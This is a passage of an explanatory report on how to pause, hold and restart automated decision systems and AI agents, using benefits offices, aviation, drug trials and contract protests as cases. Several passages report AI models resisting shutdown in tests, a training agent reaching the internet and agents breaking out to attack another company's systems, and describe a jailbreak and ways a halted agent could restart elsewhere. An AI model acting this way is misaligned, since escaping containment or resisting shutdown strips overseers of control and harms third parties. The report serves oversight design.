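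Mushkani suggests illustrative thresholds of 1.2 for D, one predicted hazard per 10,000 hours, and 30 minutes of lost access in a day, but each city would set its own.

1. The controller proposes an action, such as cutting power to a district, and the software calculates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its limit, the action goes ahead.
3. If any monitor is outside its limit, the software works out which level of hold applies, logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and applies the fallback for that level instead of the proposed action.
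4. It starts a timer and a review.

While a decision is on hold, a fallback keeps each service running under simpler rules. During a power shortage, cuts rotate between areas, with a limit on how unevenly they fall, and clinics and lifts have a protected supply. An occupied building stays between 20 and 24 °C. Traffic lights follow a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. The city may use only fallbacks that have already passed drills and simulations. Before launch, it would also run the controller without letting it act, and rehearse the holds with operators and community groups.

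Mushkani offers a proof that if the power fallback keeps D at or below 1.2 at every step, D will also stay within 1.2 over any longer period. The proof does not hold if the groups' needs change at different rates. Suppose that in one hour each group needs 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) and loses half of it. In the next hour, the protected group needs 20 MWh, everyone else needs 80, and nobody loses power. The cuts are even in each hour, but over both hours the protected group loses 10 of 40 MWh (25%) and the others lose 10 of 100 (10%), so D is 2.5. A city that cares about the total burden also has to cap D over the whole period.

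### What the simulations found

Mushkani tested the proposal in three simulations, all on synthetic data. The power simulation covers one day with a shortage. Its ordinary controller minimises an objective that disadvantages customers with medical or accessibility needs.

| | Ordinary controller | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Power lost by protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Power lost by everyone else | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
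| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

The total loss is about 76.5 MWh in both columns, so the fallback only shifts the loss between groups. At a ratio of 1, both groups would lose the same share of what they need. At 0.69, everyone else loses a share about 1.45 times (1/0.69) as large as the protected group's. That is well above the 1.2 level that triggers an override, but the rule applies only when protected customers lose the larger share, so this disparity does not trigger one.

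The figures imply that protected customers account for about a quarter of demand, so they would lose about 19 MWh under an even split. A cap of 1.2 in both directions would keep their loss at or above about 16.5 MWh. The extra protection may be deliberate, since a power cut does more harm to someone who depends on medical equipment. But a city should decide openly how much more the other customers should bear, and a one-way ratio does not require that.

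In the building simulation, a community centre lowers its heating at 20:00 although older people stay until 22:00. Letting staff override the schedule removes two hours of discomfort and uses 77 more kilowatt-hours, an increase of about 1.1%. A correct schedule would presumably have the same effect.

In the traffic simulation, the fallback cuts the median pedestrian wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and adds 6.0 seconds to the average vehicle delay. Buses also keep more even intervals. The average pedestrian wait falls by 48.2 seconds. If every second counts equally and each vehicle carries one person, the fallback saves time overall when there are fewer than about eight vehicles per pedestrian. On a road with few pedestrians, it could add more delay than it removes.

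These results illustrate the trade-offs but don't show how large they would be in a real city. The gain in the power simulation depends on how unfair Mushkani made the ordinary controller. City staff and community groups advised on the monitors and fallbacks, but they supplied no operating records and endorsed none of the thresholds.

The benefits board could use the same ratio to check its suspicion about people with irregular wages, provided it counts only wrongful stops. If the model wrongly stops 3% of these claimants' payments and 1% of everyone else's, D is 3. Counting all stops could give a high ratio simply because irregular wages lead to more real overpayments. Once a fallback is running, the monitors measure the fallback, so a good reading is not evidence that the paused model has improved.

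### Why AI agents are harder to pause

A benefits model that only produces scores is fairly easy to hold, because the office can ignore the scores. An AI agent is harder to hold because it also acts. Perez separates the model, which can only produce a request such as "send this email", from the program that has access to the email account and carries out the request. The two often run on different companies' servers. As a result, an agent can be halted in at least six places, and each leaves something running or unresolved.

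| Where the halt applies | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued may still go ahead |
| The agent's access to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or use another tool |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already issued |
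| The computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who can buy chips, not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The logs may be damaged |

None of these halts undoes what the agent has already done outside its own system, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with an agent that stops payments, writes to claimants and refers debts to a collection firm. If the board cuts off the agent's model at 10 a.m., letters already in the queue may still go out at noon, and the firm will keep pursuing the debts it received the day before. The fallback therefore has to include cancelling pending actions and correcting completed ones.

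Correcting the harm an agent causes may take much longer than halting the agent. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even after the agent is halted, the plants take days to recover, and people need another source of water in the meantime.

Some AI models have also resisted being shut down in controlled tests, so a halt should rely on controls that the agent cannot change.

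The law offers little guidance on these choices. The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that state. Perez found no law that provides for halting an agent in several places at once or sets the order for doing so. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a company to preserve the model and its operating records after a stop, which would help investigators work out what the agent had done.

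### Choosing and rehearsing a fallback

The benefits office could prepare its fallback in seven steps.

1. **List the decisions.** For each kind of decision the model makes, write down what the claimant would receive if it were on hold for a day, a week or a month.
2. **Compare the alternatives.** Work out what it would cost to leave the claimant's position unchanged, to pay provisionally or to return to the previous rule. Decide in advance whether the city will reclaim provisional payments.
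3. **Count the staff.** If clerks spent half an hour on each of the 10,000 monthly claims, they would need 5,000 hours, which is more than thirty full-time jobs. An office without that many clerks should hold fewer cases or pay people provisionally.
4. **Trace what the fallback relies on.** Include data, passwords, suppliers and servers, and replace anything that would go off with the model.
5. **Set the order of the shutdown.** Name who will stop new decisions, cancel queued letters and debt referrals, save the logs and correct what has already gone out.
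6. **Rehearse with the model disconnected.** Start with copies of one day's claims, about 330 files, so that a failure leaves nobody unpaid. Check whether the right people would have received the right amount on time, and calculate the disparity ratio in both directions.
7. **Rehearse again after any change.** HMRC's pilot included an early check of payroll records, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. When experienced staff were unavailable for the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the process because it was too complicated for them. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had made no formal assessment of the risks.

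## Setting the time limit and the conditions for restarting

Even if a fallback works well, someone eventually has to decide whether to restart the original system. Lawmakers have mostly left this open. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. Anyone designing a hold therefore has to decide whether it expires automatically, who must justify an extension, how many extensions to allow and what proof to require before a restart.

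### Lifting a hold without restarting the system

Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, a pressed stop button stays engaged until a person releases it by hand. Releasing it must not start the machine; somebody must then give a separate start command. The rule protects people who are out of sight of the person at the button. A worker who clears a jam at one end of a conveyor may release the button without knowing that a colleague still has an arm in the rollers at the other end.

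An oversight board can treat lifting a hold and restarting the system as two decisions. The board decides whether its reason for the hold still applies. If it doesn't, the benefits office decides whether the model is ready to run, after checking that the model's data are current and that there are enough clerks to handle appeals.

On the earlier figures, the model stops about 830 payments a month. If the office skips the second decision, and the software stores these stops during a thirty-day pause and releases them when it ends, about 830 households will lose their payments on the same morning. The office should discard the stored decisions and have the model score those claims again.

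A pause that expires automatically seems to break the machinery rule, because a timer restarts the model. The board can avoid this by letting only its prohibition expire, so that a named official at the office still has to sign the restart. The office wants to use the model again, so it will probably not leave the model off for long.

The rule does not transfer completely, however. It assumes that a stopped machine is harmless, while a stopped benefits system may leave people unpaid.

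### Time limits in use

| Hold | Time limit | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer, Right-to-Override | 4 hours | The hold ends |
| Municipal controller, Right-to-Override | 72 hours | The hold ends |
| Civic board, Right-to-Override | 30 days | The hold ends |
| US Clean Air Act emergency order | 60 days, or longer if the agency sues | The order lapses |
| Urgent measure, GDPR art. 66 | 3 months | The measure lapses |
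| US clinical hold on a drug trial | None | The trial stays stopped |
| US grounding order for the Boeing 737 MAX | None | The aircraft stay grounded |

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* attaches heavier duties to longer holds. An engineer can stop the algorithm for four hours if there is an immediate risk to safety or integrity, and the stop must be logged and reviewed. A civic board can suspend it for thirty days if the harm is material, persistent or systemic, and this hold also requires a mitigation plan and public notice. The paper also allows a three-day hold, and all three in succession would keep the algorithm off for 33 days and 4 hours.

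The Clean Air Act lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a polluter to stop immediately if the danger is imminent and going to court first would take too long. The order lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. The EPA used this power on 14 May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with oil droplets. The government sued on 12 July, the fifty-ninth day. The time limit did not keep the refinery in business. Its owner, which already had money troubles, filed for bankruptcy the same day the government sued.

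If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, does not respond, a new drug trial can start but a halted one cannot restart. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may begin thirty days after applying if the FDA has not objected. If the FDA imposes a clinical hold, the trial stays stopped until the agency expressly lifts the hold. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within thirty days. Once the company has sent a complete response to the problems, the agency has thirty days to lift or keep the hold and give its reasons, but the trial stays on hold if the agency misses that deadline.

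The FDA's deadline therefore limits how long the agency may take to answer, not how long the hold may last. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine worldwide after a volunteer in Britain fell ill. The British trial resumed after six days, while the American one, which the FDA had put on hold, resumed after forty-seven days.

### Deciding whether to extend

Whoever wants a pause to continue should have to say what there is still to learn. Suppose the benefits board has held a payment stop for a month, the reviewer has not finished, and there is a 10% chance that the stop is wrong. On the earlier figures, letting it go ahead costs €1,000 on average. Another month on hold costs €90 and gives the reviewer some chance, q, of finishing. Assume that she gets the answer right if she finishes and that the stop goes ahead if she does not. The extension is then worthwhile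 when 1,000q > 90, which means she needs at least a 9% chance of finishing. In general, the condition is

q > (1 − p)d / (pH)

where p, H and d mean the same as before, with d covering only the extra month. If p is only 2%, she needs a 49% chance of finishing.

The board should be more skeptical of a repeated request for an extension. A reviewer who has twice failed to finish in a month is less likely to finish in the next one, and if she has read most of the file without finding an error, p has fallen too. The board should cap the total number of days instead of the number of extensions, because three extensions could add three weeks or three months. It should also count a new pause on the same evidence as an extension, so that no one can avoid the cap by renaming the hold.

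Either side may gain from stalling. The office can send records late to wait out a hold that expires by itself, and the overseer can prolong a hold that lasts until it is lifted by repeatedly calling the office's answers incomplete. The FDA's clock starts only when the company's response is complete, which deters late answers but leaves room for the agency to stall. A benefits board could stop its own clock while the office owes it records, provided it lists at the start which records it wants.

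### Proof of a fix: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 with an order that stayed in force until the agency rescinded it. It did so 616 days later, on 18 November 2020.

In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor had led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA proposed conditions for returning the aircraft to service in August 2020 and took public comments on them. The final conditions required new software that compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and cannot overpower the pilot. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before using it again. Pilots needed new training, including simulator time. For newly built aircraft, the FAA carried out the final inspections itself instead of delegating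 them to Boeing.

As with a machine, lifting the hold did not automatically restart flights. An airline first had to meet the conditions, so the first US passenger flight took place on 29 December, 41 days after the FAA rescinded its order.

The lack of an end date helped the FAA resist pressure. Boeing kept forecasting an early return, and in December 2019 the FAA's head told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. At about that time, a review found the wiring problem, in which a short circuit could have moved the tail surface that helps raise or lower the nose. A nine-month hold would have been expiring then. The FAA could presumably have renewed it, but Boeing could have pressed the agency to keep to the original date. The delay was expensive, and in January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

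Proof of a fix covers only known faults. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a problem unrelated to the earlier software fault. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and, eighteen days later, approved an inspection that let them return one at a time. This proof took far less time than proof of the software fix because inspectors could see whether the bolts were there.

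### A disputed fault: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had no published list of conditions to meet when the US government restricted its two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and did not detail the national-security concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

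Anthropic disputed that this justified withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. It said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

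Even so, Anthropic trained the filter mentioned earlier, a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Secretary publicly confirmed the change.

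Access to the models returned in stages. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

It is unclear what the new classifier proved. If Anthropic's comparison is right, it refuses programmers more often in order to block something attackers could get from other models. The government could reply that the bypass mattered because a safeguard that fails on a minor request may also fail on a serious one. But by that reasoning, blocking one technique should not have been very reassuring. Anthropic reports that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so this judgement cannot explain why only the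 new ones were acceptable.

The commitments also went well beyond the reported bypass. An overseer who can hold a system indefinitely can ask for things unrelated to the reason for the hold. It is unclear whether this happened here, because Anthropic says the commitments partly continue existing work. Writing the restart conditions into the order would make such demands easier to spot.

Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If governments and companies agreed on such a scale in advance, they could use the same score to decide both when to stop a model and when to let it return. If Anthropic's tests are correct, the Amazon technique would presumably score low for what it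 adds to existing tools.

### A company restarting itself: OpenAI

OpenAI announced its restart conditions while its pause was still in effect. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access reached a public chatbot. An automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down manually two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

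OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and search the system for further weaknesses. The pause was temporary for the other models, but OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

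Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, once it had added safeguards and barred internet access during frontier training. The pause was much shorter than the grounding of the 737 MAX, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions for restarting. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Their findings suggest that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, though they do not by themselves show that the restart was premature.

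In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an ID, and that whenever the job needs output from a model, the software checks whether Control Room still authorises that ID. The delay arises because the software stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

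The 35 seconds started at the decision to stop, but September's two and a half hours started at the alert, so the two times are not directly comparable. A faster switch would save little time if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding whether to stop.

Control Room also affects restarts, because every research job that runs an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. A terminated job stays off under its old ID, but from Raj's description, a researcher might be able to start a similar job under a new one. If so, someone would also have to withdraw the approval to make the stop last.

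OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similar checkpoints for a government AI project. Under these rules, developers must prove safety before they continue, even if nobody has found a fault. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make safety arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

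### How much proof a benefits office needs

A restart can also proceed one part at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke out onto the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It first restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then checked each workload individually.

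The benefits office could start with one claim in ten. On the earlier figures, the model would stop about 83 payments a month in this group. If clerks checked them all and found no serious errors, the board could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 3.6%. This is just under the 3.8% at which holding every stop becomes worthwhile with the flawed review.

But a sound model might easily fail this test. At its normal rate in the earlier example, with serious errors in 2% of stops, clerks would find at least one error about 81% of the time. A fairer test would cover a full month's 830 stops. Clerks would then typically find about 17 serious errors, enough to conclude with the same confidence that the model's error rate is below about 3.1%. The larger check takes 415 hours of clerks' time instead of 42. Both results assume that the clerks miss nothing.

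The office can run the larger test during the pause if the model keeps scoring claims in the background. The gradual restart would still be useful, because the test cannot show whether letters go out correctly or whether staff can keep up with appeals. Someone other than the model's supplier should check the results, since the supplier wants the model back in use.

### Pauses that turn into vetoes

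US senators can delay a nomination by placing a "hold" on it, which signals that they will object if the Senate tries to approve it without a full vote. The Senate normally approves military promotions in batches without such a vote. In February 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville began holding the promotions of senior officers to protest a Pentagon policy that paid travel costs for service members who had to go to another state for an abortion.

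The Senate could still vote on officers one at a time, and did so for a few of the most senior, but voting on everyone would have taken months. By December, the holds covered more than 400 people. Tuberville released most of the holds on 5 December, although the Pentagon had not changed its policy, and the Senate approved about 425 promotions that day.

Evidence could not have ended these holds, because the dispute was not about the officers. Placing a hold was also much easier than overcoming one. A benefits board would have the same problem if any member could hold a case indefinitely and lifting each hold took a ten-minute vote. Clearing 400 cases would take about 67 hours of meetings. The board should require members to give a reason for every hold that concerns the decision being held, let single-member holds expire, and allow one vote to lift many holds.

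The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010 had an end date, but drilling did not resume when it ended. The Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt on 28 May. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued along with other companies, and a court blocked the order on 22 June. The department issued a second order on 12 July that was due to run until 30 November. It lifted that order early, on 12 October, but did not approve the first new well of the kind it had halted until 28 February 2011, nine months after the first order.

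The department's reason for the extra delay was that companies first had to show they could contain a blowout in deep water, and the equipment for this was not ready until early 2011. If a restart condition depends on something that nobody has built yet, the hold will last at least until it is built, whatever end date the order sets.

A US government report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium on the Gulf Coast Economy* (2010), estimated that the moratorium temporarily reduced employment in the region by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The estimate excludes any losses from the additional wait for permits.

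The judge held the department in contempt for issuing the second order. An appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2012 because the injunction had prohibited enforcing the first order but had not clearly prohibited issuing a new one. A rule against repeat pauses therefore has to expressly cover new orders on the same grounds.

### Pauses that run out before anyone has an answer

Hamburg's use of the GDPR's three-month urgent measure shows how an expiry date can work badly. In May 2021, the city's data protection authority ordered Facebook not to use WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. It then asked the European Data Protection Board to make the measure final. In July, the Board refused because it lacked the evidence to establish that Facebook was using the data in this way. It asked the Irish authority, Facebook's main regulator in the EU, to investigate. Hamburg's order expired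 in August, before regulators had established whether Facebook was doing what the order prohibited.

Norway's authority used the same power against Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2023. From 4 August, it banned Meta from using personal data for behavioural advertising in Norway without a valid legal basis. It also asked the Board for a final decision. On 27 October, a week before the ban expired, the Board told the Irish authority to impose a permanent ban across the European Economic Area.

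The Norwegian authority had an advantage because nobody disputed that Meta was using the data, and the argument was mainly about whether the law allowed it. Three months was enough for the Board to settle that legal question, but would not have been enough to establish what was happening inside a company. An oversight board that knows whether it faces a legal or a factual question can set the length of its pause accordingly, and it should demand the records it needs at the start.

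### Choosing what happens by default

Whether a neglected hold should expire depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose the benefits board forgets about a payment stop it has put on hold, and the stop has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the hold expires, the average loss is €1,000. If the hold continues, the city loses an average of €90 a month by continuing to pay. Expiry is cheaper only if the board would otherwise forget about the case for more than about eleven months.

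The answer reverses for a new claim that the model has approved but the office will not pay during the review. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is invalid, letting the hold expire costs €200 on average, while each month on hold costs €900. If the harm from the hold builds up steadily, letting it expire is better after about a week.

The best argument for automatic expiry is that delay rarely hurts the overseers themselves, and a deadline gives them a reason to finish. This may have helped the EPA and the Norwegian authority, which both got what they needed in the last days before the deadline. Automatic expiry also makes it safer to let one person call a pause, because a mistaken or malicious pause soon ends.

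Open-ended holds make most sense when a restart could kill people and nobody knows how long a repair will take. An automatic return to service would have been indefensible for the 737 MAX, for example. But an open-ended hold needs as much evidence as a veto, and the overseer should have a deadline for answering whenever the operator offers proof of a fix.

A reasonable compromise for the benefits board is to treat the model and individual cases differently. A pause of the whole model could last thirty days, with extensions up to ninety days in total. After that, the board would have to let the office restart the model or argue for a veto. If reviewers had not finished checking a decision to stop someone's payments, that decision could stay on hold after the restart, as long as the city kept paying the claimant.

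## Connecting individual appeals to pauses

Most of the pauses described so far start when an overseer or staff member suspects a fault, but an appeal starts with the claimant, who usually sees only her own case. Her appeal can put the decision about her on hold and then, together with other people's appeals, show whether the model itself needs a pause.

### Whether an appeal should hold the decision

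Under a rule of suspensive effect, an appeal puts the contested decision on hold. If the benefits office had such a rule, it would have to keep paying every claimant who appealed in time. Without the rule, a claimant would have to ask for a hold, and her payments would remain stopped until someone granted it.

Suppose the model stops 2,500 payments in three months and 50 of these stops (2%) are seriously wrong. Of the claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped, 30% appeal, as do 4% of the others. This produces 15 justified appeals and 98 unjustified ones. Each appeal takes three months, and the tribunal always decides correctly. As before, a wrong stop costs the claimant €10,000 if it takes effect, and continuing a payment to someone who is not entitled to it costs the city €100 a month.

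Without a hold, the 15 appellants with justified appeals lose €150,000 in total. An automatic hold prevents this loss and costs the city €300 for each unjustified appeal. Suppose instead that appellants must request a hold, and that an officer spends €20 worth of time on each case and grants a hold to 80% of the appellants with justified appeals and 20% of the others.

| Unjustified appeals | Loss with no hold | Loss with an automatic hold | Loss with a hold on request |
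|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | €150,000 | €29,400 | €38,100 |
| 138 | €150,000 | €41,400 | €41,300 |
| 500 | €150,000 | €150,000 | €70,300 |

The automatic hold is cheaper until about 138 people file unjustified appeals. It could easily attract more than that, because anyone who appeals gets three more months of payments. If about one in five of the correctly stopped claimants appealed, the automatic hold would save nothing. But the figures for a hold on request were calculated as if everybody knows to ask for one. Each wrongly treated appellant who doesn't ask adds about €8,000 to the average loss.

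### Payment until the hearing: Goldberg v. Kelly

New York City used to stop welfare payments before offering a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires the hearing to come first. The city had to tell the claimant its reasons and let her present her case in person and question adverse witnesses before an impartial official.

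Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that a wrong stop could leave an eligible person with nothing to live on while she waited. The Court accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never recover the money. In the terms used earlier, the Court thought H was much larger than d.

Justice Black predicted in dissent that if governments could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. This objection is serious because such investigations would shift the delay from current recipients to new applicants.

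Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend the rule to Social Security disability benefits. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. Because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, the Court expected wrongly stopping them to do less harm. That may not have been true for Eldridge, who had lost his home to foreclosure after the payments stopped, as Justice Brennan noted in dissent.

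This hold only works if the claimant hears about the decision before it takes effect. Under federal rules for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, a state must usually give at least ten days' notice before it cuts someone's services. If the person requests a hearing within that time, the services generally continue until the hearing is decided, though the state may try to recover their cost if the person loses. A benefits model that stopped payments on the day it sent the notice would leave claimants no time to request a hearing before they lost the money.

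### Germany's default hold and its exceptions

Section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure makes the hold the default. If somebody files an objection to an official order, or sues to annul it, the order has no effect for the time being. There are four main exceptions:

- demands for taxes, fees and similar public charges
- police orders that cannot wait
- decisions that another statute exempts
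- decisions that the authority orders to take effect immediately, because the public interest or somebody's overriding private interest requires it.

In the last case, the authority normally has to justify the urgency in writing. The affected person can then ask a court to restore the hold, and in the other three cases she can ask it to order one. The court quickly assesses whether the appeal is likely to succeed and weighs the interests on each side, much as a court does for an injunction. If the authority has already carried out its decision, the court can order it to undo the effects.

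This arrangement requires the authority, which knows the rules and employs lawyers, to justify any exception. A benefits office could do the same by automatically pausing every decision to stop payments that is appealed, but letting an official lift the pause in a particular case, for example when the claimant has died and somebody else is collecting the money.

German jobseekers get less protection, however. Disputes about their benefits go to separate social courts under different statutes. Lawmakers have removed the default pause for cuts to basic income support, even though its recipients are among the people least able to wait for a ruling. A claimant who appeals a cut therefore has to ask a court to pause it.

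Section 80 also does little for someone whose first application is refused, because suspending a refusal does not produce a payment. She instead needs an order under section 123 of the code requiring the authority to pay her provisionally.

### Contract protests and whether people abuse an easy hold

A company that loses a US government contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a timely protest automatically stops the agency from awarding the contract. If the agency has already awarded it, work must stop if the agency learns of the protest within ten days of the award or within five days of the date it offers for a required debriefing on its choice. The hold lasts until GAO decides, which it must do within 100 days.

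The agency can override the hold if a senior official finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow it to wait. After an award, it can also do so by finding that continuing is in the best interests of the United States. The protester can challenge an override in court.

If easy holds invite abuse, the abuse should be visible in bid protests, because a protest can stop a contract worth millions without a judge's approval. A company whose own contract is about to expire may even earn money during the delay. National Law Review's *GAO's FY 2026 Bid Protest Report* gives the protest figures for the past five fiscal years.

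| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Protests that brought some relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 (13%) | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 (31%) | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 (16%) | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 (14%) | 52% |
| 2026 | 1,587 | 412 | 43 (10%) | 50% |

The 10% is the lowest rate in annual reports going back to fiscal year 2001, according to Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026). It covers only protests that reached a ruling, so it is weaker evidence of abuse than it looks. In many more cases, the agency took corrective action voluntarily, and GAO closed the case. Altogether, half of the protests brought the company some relief.

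Some of the protests that made agencies give way may have been wrong. Agencies do not have to report why they gave way, and some may have done so because reopening a competition was quicker than defending it for 100 days. A company may also have lost again when the competition was reopened. GAO sustained only 2.7% of the cases it closed, so the share of protests that exposed a serious mistake is probably between 2.7% and 50%. On the benefits office's figures, a three-month hold with a perfect review at the end is worthwhile if that share is above 2.9%, which is true for most of the range.

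Filings have also fallen by 22% since 2023, so the automatic hold has not led to a growing number of protests. This evidence applies only partly to benefits, because a protester usually pays lawyers and risks annoying a customer, whereas a benefits claimant may appeal for free and keep receiving money.

The 100-day limit can be extended when GAO closes. GAO closed for 43 days during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and extended its deadlines by up to 43 days, so any holds attached to its 249 open cases could last up to 143 days.

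A case from the year before shows what the hold protects. In a competition to supply military satellite terminals, the Air Force required products that were already certified, then chose one that was not. A losing bidder, ATP Gov, protested too late for an automatic hold, so the winner started work. GAO (2025) reported to Congress that ATP won its protest, but the Air Force refused to rerun the competition, partly because ending the contract would cost too much. GAO concluded that ATP had no effective relief. The winner's price was about $180 million against ATP's $300 million, so the government may not have lost money, but ATP said it would have offered a different terminal had it known the real requirements.

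### The right to contest an automated decision

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human review of an automated decision and the right to contest it, but not the right to have the decision paused in the meantime. A bank could automatically refuse a loan, receive a complaint and leave the refusal in place until an employee reviewed it. The article also sets no specific deadline for that review.

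The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar gap. As Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains, the Act lets organisations make automated decisions on broader grounds than EU law does, including their own legitimate interests. In return, they must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask, but none of these safeguards suspends the decision.

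Article 18 of the GDPR comes closer, because it lets someone who disputes the accuracy of her data require the organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks. A claimant could use this to keep the office from relying on a disputed wage record in its next decision. But the article has exceptions, including for important public interests, and it does not require the office to restart a payment it has already stopped.

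Any hold must therefore come from other law or the organisation's own rules. The same is true of online platforms. For example, a post that Meta has removed generally stays down while Meta's Oversight Board or an EU dispute body considers an appeal.

Uber's drivers had the same problem. Uber is the platform mentioned earlier that was fined for automated account deactivations over suspected fraud or low ratings, and CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the fine as €824,990,000. CNIL, the French data protection authority, received the drivers' complaint in 2020 and worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, which imposed the fine in August 2026. The Dutch authority found that software had permanently removed some drivers for low ratings. It also found that drivers lacked adequate opportunities to challenge the decisions, according to *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over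 driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026).

Uber has appealed. CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's defence that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost income.

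The appeal probably delays the fine. When Uber appealed against an earlier Dutch fine, the appeal suspended payment until a final decision (Euronews, 2024). So the company keeps its money during the appeal, although it could afford to pay and collect a refund later. Its drivers, however, lost their income at once and may have had rent to pay.

An automatic hold would still not suit every deactivation. A driver with poor ratings has usually worked for months, and letting him continue for another two weeks does little harm unless passengers have reported danger. But a driver who is inflating fares could keep doing so during a hold. If fraud suspensions are brief, an appeal would often take longer than the suspension, and drivers would benefit more from a rule that a person must check each suspension within a day.

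### When appeals should pause the whole model

If the tribunal keeps reversing the office's decisions, something may be wrong with the model. The board could adopt a reversal-rate rule, which pauses the model when successful appeals reach a set level. The level is hard to choose because people who appeal are not typical of everyone who had a payment stopped.

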